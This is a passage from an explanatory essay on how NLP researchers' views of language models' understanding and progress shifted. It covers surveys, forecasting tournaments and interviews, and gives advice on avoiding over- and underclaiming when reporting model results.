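The two sides are partly answering different questions. If the Copenhagen team found the system first, Anthropic's claim to a new discovery is weaker, even if Claude found it independently. Scientists who search the same public databases often reach the same result separately, and it would still be impressive if Claude had done so. Anthropic's reply addresses whether the team's work could have leaked through Claude's training or through Anthropic staff's access to conversations, but it doesn't settle how much Anthropic's biologists contributed.

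Dated records from Copenhagen could establish who found the pattern first, but not how Claude found it. To learn that, outsiders would need to know what instructions the agents received, which leads people told them to pursue or drop, and when someone recognised the pattern as interesting.

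## How far did expert opinion move?

Surveys are a better guide to what researchers believed than the descriptions of expert opinion that writers on both sides of these disputes often give. Borchmann, for instance, called the stochastic-parrot view the dominant verdict in linguistics. However, the surveys differed in both their questions and their respondents.

### What researchers believed in 2022

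*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. (Julian Michael had also written the 2020 critique of the octopus paper.) The survey, known as the NLP Community Metasurvey, ran in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who completed it, the results cover only the 327 who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main publications, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that standard.

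Of those who took a side, 51% agreed with the statement that most closely addressed Bender and Koller's thesis: "Some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ..."

The statement is about what is possible, so a respondent could agree with it and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. People who disagreed accepted an in-principle claim much like Bender and Koller's. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Two people who expected the same things of future models might therefore have given opposite answers.

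The even split also depends on who answered. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. For the total to be 51%, about 37% of everyone outside the United States must have agreed. With the membership's proportions and the same answers within each group, the result would have been

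0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37% ≈ 45%

Men were also more likely to agree than women (58% versus 37%). So "about half" is a fair summary, but the survey can't show which side had the majority.

Respondents also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Some text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
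| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Existing techniques, scaled up, will solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Respondents knew that understanding was controversial, but they greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale. The 30-point gap in the third row was the largest in the survey. A researcher who attacked the belief that scale would solve everything might have thought half the field held it, but only about one in six did. Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made slightly larger errors on average than the less confident groups.

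The statement that 17% agreed with covered every important problem and only techniques that already existed, so anyone who expected even one problem to need a new idea had to reject it. The other 83% therefore didn't necessarily expect larger models to disappoint. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Michael and colleagues also left undefined.

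### Later surveys asked other questions

For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, though about 40% thought that future systems based on similar technology would be. When respondents chose which things on a list they considered intelligent, the share who chose ChatGPT-like systems fell between the shares for ants and amoebas.

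Opinion varied with seniority. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs called current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Surveying a larger share of students would therefore have raised the percentage who called these systems intelligent, even if no one had changed their mind.

Højer and colleagues suggest that opinion on understanding had moved, but their results are hard to compare with those of the 2022 survey. Only 36% of their respondents said that current systems lacked language understanding, whereas the 2022 survey found an even split. However, their respondents were choosing from a list of things that current systems lack, and leaving an item unticked is weaker than saying that the systems have that ability. For example, 47% did not tick "embodiment", although ChatGPT has no body. The systems of late 2024 could also process images, so the nearest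 comparison from 2022 is a separate statement about models with access to images and other data. A third of the 2022 respondents rejected that statement, which is close to 36%.

The third survey accompanied a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025). Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The sample of 475 was 67% academic and 53% North American, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. That headline mentions only language models, but the question covered all current AI approaches.

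Participants also chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76% figure may therefore come from a self-selected part of the sample.

These numbers don't show whether belief in scale rose or fell, because the survey questions were about different things. In the AAAI survey, 24% did not call it unlikely that existing techniques would reach AGI. That is more than the 17% who thought in 2022 that existing techniques would be enough to solve every problem in NLP, but less than the 57% who saw recent models as significant steps towards AGI. The "existing" techniques had also changed, since by 2025 they included reasoning models, which hardly anyone had in mind in 2022.

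The Forecasting Research Institute did ask the same people the same question twice, but on another subject. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.) The question was how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

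Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the whole group, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point. This is good evidence of a small rise in expectations, but it doesn't show whether the panel now thought that models understand or reason. The survey closed nine days before OpenAI announced its disproof of Erdős's conjecture, so it missed the year's main mathematical results.

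### How some researchers changed their minds

For an oral history published in 2025, Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers. The interviews suggest what changed some researchers' minds, but they can't show how common such changes were, since journalists chose the interviewees and edited their recollections.

Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, recalled in an interview that he gave GPT-3 some logic questions soon after its release in 2020. He expected it to fail, and planned to show his group that it had memorised everything that impressed them and was only "a party trick". After several attempts, he had to tell them it was much more than that. The interview doesn't include his questions, so the story is better evidence that his opinion changed than of what GPT-3 could do. He had at least decided beforehand what would count against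 the model, and he accepted the result when it went the other way.

Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and described the experience as a "career-existential crisis". Sam Bowman, then at New York University, changed his view more gradually. He checked submissions to a public ranking of language systems and noticed that more and more of the progress came from using old or simple ideas on a larger scale. Most people around him assumed that models would not get much better than BERT without a new breakthrough.

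Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, remembered reading the 2022 survey at his first conference and thinking that the people in it sounded like "nutcases". He dismissed those who believed that scale would lead to general intelligence until ChatGPT came out a few months later.

Ray Mooney of the University of Texas changed only part of his view. He still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, but he hadn't realised that a wrong model could do "amazing things" with enough data. Both parts of that position would be hard to capture in a survey with only one question about language models.

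Other researchers did not change their minds. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen, one of Højer's co-authors, did not think that language was a solved problem. She also thought the underlying principle had not changed, because researchers had been training models on large amounts of text and reusing the results since about 2013. Bender considered the move towards chatbots "a dead end". Better answers from GPT-3 wouldn't refute either of them, because Rogers was talking about the principle behind the models, and Bender's definition of meaning allows a system to perform well without understanding anything.

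Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, is hard to place on either side. She was excited that GPT-3 got about two-thirds of common-sense questions right when GPT-2 had got almost none. In late 2023 she reported that the latest GPT models seemed good at multiplication but became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. Some people asked whether she had done her experiments correctly, which had never happened to her before. She said it was almost as if she had "hurt their baby". Tal Linzen of New York University pointed out that some participants in these discussions have a stake in a very valuable company.

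Researchers' work changed faster than their stated beliefs. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many research problems disappeared within a day of ChatGPT's release. A week later, people at a major conference were asking whether it would be the last one. A year after that, Dugan found the same conference full of work on prompting and evaluating language models. NLP researchers had accepted the models as their main tool and subject but still disagreed about what the models understood.

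### Forecasts that were too low

A forecast with a date and a probability can be scored for accuracy, unlike an opinion about understanding. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers, out of 172.

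Three of the AI questions concerned scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
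| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

One common way to score a forecast is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome and a lower score is better. A language model's loss on a single token has the same formula. For the Olympiad, a forecast of 8.6% scores 2.45 and a forecast of 2.3% scores 3.77. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.69.

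A single surprise is weak evidence, since an event with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in 12. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as four unrelated ones would be, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. Both groups clearly expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

Both groups expected clean-energy technology to advance faster than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The experts' lead on AI is therefore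 weak evidence that they are better forecasters in general.

The 2026 panel may have been too cautious as well. One question used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured in hours of expert human work. The median expert predicted that the best model would reach 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

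### Forecasts that ran too fast

The best-known forecast on the other side is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress from 2025 to 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the scenario's own creators at the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so the advances expected in one year would take about 18 months. This is a substantial error, but much smaller than predicting no progress would have been.

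A larger group was more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey about the year ahead. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These are some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
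| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even this enthusiastic group overestimated progress on only one of the four tests, SWE-bench. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held down the score, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI's later audit found that about 16% or more were faulty, so a model that solved every task correctly might still have scored below 88%. The group more clearly overestimated public concern, which rose much less than expected.

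These results don't show that forecasters had learned from the errors of 2022. The 421 forecasters were different people, they volunteered because they follow AI closely, and they were forecasting only one year ahead. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy in predicting next year's test scores is little help in judging who is right about when such machines will arrive.

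### What the evidence allows

Before ChatGPT, about half of the surveyed NLP authors accepted that understanding was possible in text-only models, so the field had not dismissed the idea. Nor did the field believe that scale was enough. Many researchers did underestimate what the models would soon be able to do. The tournament forecasts are better evidence of this than anyone's memories, because the forecasters gave their probabilities before they knew the results.

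Nobody appears to have published a survey that puts the 2022 statement to a similar sample of NLP authors again, so it is unknown whether researchers have since changed their minds about understanding. If a repeat found more agreement, the increase might come from newer researchers rather than changed minds, because many people who were students when ChatGPT appeared now write the papers. Questioning the original respondents again, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its panel, would separate the two explanations.

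## Why do confident verdicts about language models go wrong?

Many verdicts that turned out to be wrong began with a sound experiment. For example, GPT-4 did fail at disguised planning problems, but it was a mistake to conclude from this that no language model could plan. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Sam Bowman examined how mistakes like this spread through research papers. He presented the paper at the ACL's annual conference in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but researchers have kept the habits he described even after newer models replaced the ones he used as examples.

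### Old failures cited against new models

Bowman's main example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang. They wrote a program that added a distracting sentence to passages from SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. The added sentences fooled many of the best systems but not people.

SQuAD answers receive an F1 score, which gives partial credit. If P is the share of the system's words that belong to the right answer, and R is the share of the right answer's words that the system gave, then

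F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system that answers "Manchester" when the right answer is "Manchester United" has P = 1 and R = 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67, or 67 out of 100. Bowman compared the best system from the 2017 experiment with two later ones:

| System | Year | Original passages | Altered passages, harder version | Altered passages, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
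| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, the gap to a perfect score on the harder version fell from 61 points to 31. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 results as if they described current systems. Tal Linzen, for instance, cited them in 2020 to support his claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on unfamiliar kinds of examples.

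The newer scores give Linzen some support, since XLNet still lost 20 points on the harder passages. But a reader who knew only the 2017 figures would have thought the weakness was about twice as large.

Bowman also found that papers analysing models' weaknesses appear long after the models. In a random sample of ten such papers from a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after the summer of 2019, five examined only BERT, and the median delay was nearly three years. At another conference later that year, the median delay was two years. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers often choose an older model to reproduce a known effect. But someone who reads all the recent papers on a subject will find the successes of new models next to the failures of old ones, and may wrongly conclude that the successes can't be real.

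Performance can differ greatly between generations of language models. On a small common-sense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, released two years later, scored 96%. The two models work so similarly that researchers could usually have run an analysis designed for BERT on DeBERTa unchanged.

### Claims that grow as other papers cite them

Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument under some definitions of meaning, but he stresses that it implies little about behaviour. A translation system might build a detailed model of the world from text and use it to translate every sentence, and under Bender and Koller's definition it would still translate without meaning.

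Papers that cited the argument often turned it into a claim about performance. Utama and colleagues (2020) cited it for the finding that models succeed at language tasks by exploiting biased patterns in the data. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) cited it as proof that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, but then proposed a new way of training models on form alone, which can't teach them meaning if the proof is right.

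Papers that cited Bender and Koller stretched their argument, but readers had some reason to think it was about performance. Bender and Koller had themselves predicted that text-only models would fail at particular tasks, including simple sums.

A different kind of exaggeration comes from tests that researchers build from a model's own mistakes. Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, and a researcher collects the other 500 as a new test. The same model that scored 95% now scores 0%, and similar models will probably do badly too. Bowman adds that even a careful person could score zero on a test built this way from their own answers, because people disagree about the answers to many language questions. Such a test can show what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but its percentages don't measure general ability.

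Papers often report the percentages without this warning. Talmor and colleagues (2020) used results from one such test to claim that language models ignore negation. The *Stochastic Parrots* paper argued that "no actual language understanding is taking place", citing results from a related procedure that uses weak models to filter the data. Bowman objects that filtering can distort scores by any amount, whatever skill the test is supposed to measure.

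### Which does more harm, underclaiming or overclaiming?

Bowman thinks that understating a system's abilities can backfire, even when the system is harmful. Suppose a company uses a biased language model to screen job applications, and researchers try to discourage it by saying that the model doesn't understand language. The company can see that the model does the job, so it stops trusting the researchers and also ignores their accurate warning about bias.

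He gives two further reasons. Researchers who believe models still have their old failings will waste time on problems that newer models have already solved. And people can't prepare for mass surveillance, automated misinformation or more dangerous uses of future models if experts keep telling them that current models don't work.

Bowman presents underclaiming largely as a well-meant reaction to hype. A reader of his draft replied that academics underclaim in many fields, including some with little or no hype. Authors have an incentive to make existing methods look bad so that their own looks better, and to describe a problem as unsolved so that their solution seems necessary. They also copy citations without checking them, which is why papers keep citing retracted work. This account explains Jang and Lukasiewicz's paper better than a wish to fight hype does, because people trying to lower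 expectations would be unlikely to announce an improved model.

One paper reported 91% accuracy for its own model of moral judgement and 52%, about chance, for GPT-3. Its abstract left out that GPT-3 scored about 84% when given a few examples in its prompt.

In his reply, Bowman conceded that his account was "a little bit too charitable" to some authors. He also noted that much research on language now consists of analysis and new datasets rather than new models, and that researchers doing this work have less incentive to disparage a rival method. If researchers gain from an unfair comparison, asking them to be fair to language models won't help much, but a reviewer can ask them to rerun the comparison with a current model and a proper prompt.

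There is also a good case that overclaiming does more harm than underclaiming. Bowman agrees that hype can lead organisations to use unreliable systems where mistakes are serious. In an early version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of crediting models with human abilities "perhaps more irresponsible" than the opposite habit. Companies can spend heavily on promoting their claims, while academics who undersell a model have no comparable budget. The victims of a bad system, such as rejected job applicants, often had no say in its use, whereas few people will be hurt by declining to rely on a system that would have worked.

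That argument is strongest for decisions about whether to trust a system and much weaker for decisions about whether to guard against one. A congressional committee that believes researchers have "debunked" sudden new abilities has less reason to plan for them, and a hospital that thinks language models can't write working attack software may put off securing its computers.

### The argument from string statistics

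The mistakes so far concern evidence. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe two mistakes about what any future evidence could show. The two linguists had argued in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that language models can teach linguists something about human language. The journal invited commentaries, many of them hostile, and this paper replies to them.

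They call the first mistake the String Statistics Strawman. It is an argument in four steps:

1. Language is a system that generates grammatical sentences from underlying structures.
2. Language models, like the much simpler Markov models, are statistical models that learn from strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings can't account for language in this sense.
4. Therefore language models don't model language.

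A simple Markov model counts word sequences to predict each word from the few before it. It can't tell a grammatical sentence whose words hardly ever occur together, such as Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from an ungrammatical one that is equally rare. Futrell and Mahowald accept this limit but deny that it applies to every system that learns from strings. They compare extending it to all of them to using the Wright brothers' early flights to prove that jets can't cross the Atlantic.

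A toy grammar shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Let S become "ab" with probability 0.6, and "a", another S and "b" with probability 0.4. The grammar produces

ab (0.6), aabb (0.24), aaabbb (0.096), …

The grammar gives every string a probability, and it is recursive because S can contain another S. A Markov model that sees only the last two letters can't reproduce these strings, because "aabb" is complete and "aaabb" needs another "b", but both end in "bb". So a probabilistic model can have structure. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given language model has learned such structure.

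Some experiments show that whether a model learns a grammatical rule can depend on how developers train it. To turn "The dog that can bark is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front, even though "can" comes first. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained to form questions learned the wrong rule, based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same data with a different objective, and these models learned the correct rule, based on sentence structure.

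Futrell and Mahowald's main example of the strawman is *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025). The commentary calls the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and analyse strings, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. It concludes that a language model may quack like a duck but, "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one". The toy grammar shows that this conclusion does not follow from the models being probabilistic.

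Bolhuis and colleagues wrote before Futrell and Mahowald coined the label, and they made other arguments that the label doesn't address. They note that children learn from far less language than models do, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Futrell and Mahowald respond that linguists often train their own small models, using about 36 cents' worth of electricity. Bolhuis and colleagues also say that models learn "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language follows, as readily as real ones.

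Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reviewed the experiments in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* and similarly concluded that models often learned real and impossible languages equally well, and that the impossible languages they struggled with were more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald reply that *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, which they co-wrote, found every impossible version of English harder to learn than English. But Bolhuis and colleagues cite two other studies in which models learned reversed text just as well as normal text.

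The two sides cite the same study for opposite purposes. Musso and colleagues (2003) taught volunteers real Italian and an impossible version of it. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the volunteers learned both at a similar rate and with similar accuracy. If people can learn an impossible language too, a model's success at one doesn't show that it lacks what people have. Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise that the brain's language areas responded differently to the two. Calling the opposing view a strawman doesn't settle this part of the dispute, which is about evidence.

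### Mistaking a present limit for a permanent one

The other mistake Futrell and Mahowald identify is the As Good As It Gets Assumption, which treats the shortcomings of current models, or of current research on them, as limits in principle. Their historical example is a network that Rumelhart and McClelland trained in the 1980s to form the past tense of English verbs. The network represented words with an odd set of sound features called Wickelphones. In 1988 Pinker and Prince criticised these features at length, and many readers took this as a case against neural networks for language in general. The criticism was correct, but Wickelphones were one design choice, and later researchers abandoned them.

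The commentators listed many current limits. Most research covers written English, models learn in a different order from children, and a model trained only on text has nobody to communicate with. Futrell and Mahowald agree with much of this and want more research on other languages, speech and interaction. They accept that some of these limits could be fundamental.

Critics had already objected to this optimism. Howitt and Lidz, who study how children acquire language, complained in their commentary that support for the research programme rests on hope rather than evidence. Dingemanse and Cuskley (2026), in *For robust research, center values, not technology*, warn against treating any new technology as a magic bullet. These are fair replies to anyone who assumes that the next model will remove every weakness. A current failure doesn't show whether the limit is permanent. To find out, researchers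 need to know what causes the failure and whether it remains when they remove the cause.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced a similar problem, because their subjects can't explain why they failed a test. They distinguish competence, what a creature can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965 to explain why fluent speakers still make slips and get lost in long sentences. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argues that researchers should apply it to machines too.

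One of his examples is that babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in psychologists' experiments, babies stared longer at an object that seemed to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expected things to fall and dropped their toys because they couldn't control their hands well.

In another case, the failure did reflect a missing ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. They raised him among people and taught him as they would a child. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because the researchers had removed the obstacle of pronunciation, his failure was much better evidence that he lacked the ability than a failure to speak would have been.

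Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. Zhou and Firestone used the second approach with some meaningless patterns that image-recognition systems had confidently labeled "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The systems had to choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't answer "grey stripes". When people also had to choose from such labels, they picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict.

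Some differences remained even when the comparison was fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them did little better than guessing, though people find the task trivial. Firestone could find nothing unfair about the test, so he considered this a real difference between people and those networks.

Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models and name two forms of anthropocentric bias, the unjustified use of human standards. The first, auxiliary oversight, means overlooking the possibility that a model failed a test for some reason other than lacking the tested ability. To test whether a model knows that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied", Hu and Frank either asked it which sentence was better or checked which one it gave the higher probability. Checking probabilities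 often gave better results, because asking also requires the model to make explicit judgements about grammar. Similarly, van Duijn and colleagues note that a base model may be unable to answer a test in the required format even when its probabilities favour the right answer.

A model can also fail a test because something inside it interferes with an ability it has. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network could already contain a general method for this addition and still fail on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its score on new sums rose only after training had removed the memorised answers.

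The other form of bias, mechanistic chauvinism, means treating any difference from the human method as proof that a model lacks the ability, however well it performs. Millière and Rathkopf say a method should be judged by whether it is general. An unfamiliar procedure that correctly adds any two numbers is competence at addition, but a huge table of memorised sums is not. By this standard, Othello-GPT's many small rules count against it only if they fail in new positions.

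Researchers may also set standards that people would fail. Murphy and colleagues invented the word "glart", which could mean a group of aliens or the act of pleasing, and asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald criticise this test and, though both are linguists, weren't sure how to answer it themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and explained when that answer might be wrong. In another commentary, *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Lupyan accuses some sceptics of judging models by how well they fit one theory of grammar.

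One argument for judging models by human standards is that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point. But if the definition of an ability includes how a brain carries it out, no computer could have it, and experiments would be pointless. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning raises the same difficulty for text-only models.

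A more serious worry is that a model's defenders can always blame a low score on some hidden obstacle. Their claim that the model has the ability is useful only if they say what the obstacle is and someone removes it. They were right if the score then rises, but their explanation becomes hard to believe if the score stays low after several such attempts, as with Nim.

### How much should one result change a belief?

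Bayes' rule shows how far a result should move someone who is choosing between two explanations:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | explanation A) / P(result | explanation B)

Here P is the probability of the result if the explanation is true. In the following example, all the figures are invented, and the person starts each time at even odds, with 50% belief in each explanation:

| Result | If A is true | If B is true | Belief in A afterwards |
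|---|---|---|---|
| A model fails a test | 100% (the limit is permanent) | 80% (the limit is temporary) | 56% |
| A model passes a public test | 90% (the ability is general) | 60% (the test leaked) | 60% |
| A model passes fresh, obfuscated tasks | 80% (the ability is general) | 10% (it relies on familiar problems) | 89% |

In the first row, the odds become 1 × 1/0.8, or 1.25 to 1, a probability of 1.25/2.25 = 56%. The failure barely changes the odds because a model with a temporary limit would probably have failed too. A pass on a public test is also weak evidence, since a model trained on the answers would often pass. The last result is much stronger evidence because it is 8 times as likely under one explanation as under the other.

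If each failure multiplies the odds of a permanent limit by 1.25, ten independent failures would raise even odds to about 9.3 to 1, or 90%. But failures by models of the same year are not independent, because a single temporary cause, such as too little room to write out intermediate work, could explain them all.

A failure is stronger evidence of a permanent limit when researchers have removed the likely temporary causes. Suppose they give a newer model plenty of room and clear instructions, so that it would fail only 20% of the time if the limit were temporary. If it fails anyway, belief in a permanent limit rises from 50% to 83%.

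A single genuine success, by contrast, reduces belief in a permanent limit to zero, though passing a leaked test doesn't count as one.

### How to state a claim so that it ages well

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He deliberately left out reports of success, because developers repeat successful tests on each new model but seldom repeat the failed ones. Old reports of failure are therefore more likely to remain uncorrected in the literature.

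The worked example suggests that reports of success need a rule too. They should state whether the problems or their answers could have been in the training data, since this largely determines how much a success shows about the model's ability.

Both kinds of report should name the exact model, the date and the test, so that the claim stays true when better models appear. Readers can also use the exact name to find out whether anyone can still check the result. Dingemanse and Cuskley point out that thousands of papers from 2021 to 2023 relied on text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI withdrew in late 2023.

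The claim should also be no stronger than the test. When a model fails a task, the result supports the claim that it did not do the task, but the claim that it cannot do the task needs a further argument about why it failed. Finally, the author should say what result would show the claim to be wrong, preferably before anyone runs the experiment. Then the author can't reinterpret an unwelcome result later, and other researchers know which experiment to do next.

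Take the debunking "Language models can't plan." On the evidence of 2023, it could have read:

In 2023, without worked examples, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block-stacking problems with ordinary names, but only one when the names were disguised. This suggests that GPT-4 relies heavily on familiar words, though we have not tested whether other kinds of training would change that. This interpretation would be wrong if a better prompt let GPT-4 solve about as many disguised problems as ordinary ones.

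This version would still be correct today. The models that later solved disguised problems would have answered its open question, not refuted it.

The boast "GPT-4 scores in the top 10% on the bar exam" needs similar treatment:

> In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 297 on a simulated bar exam, above Arizona's pass mark of 273. That score is near the 90th percentile of people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed before. We have not compared it with the scores of first-time candidates or practising lawyers. Our claim that GPT-4 passes would be wrong if its total fell below 273 when experienced bar examiners graded its essays without knowing who wrote them.

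Both versions are longer and duller than the originals, and journalists will shorten them, so the most important limits belong in the title or abstract. Schaeffer and colleagues put theirs in a limitations section, and headlines about the "mirage" left them out. Corrêa and colleagues originally put "2025" in the title of their planning study, so anyone who cited it by name also gave its date.
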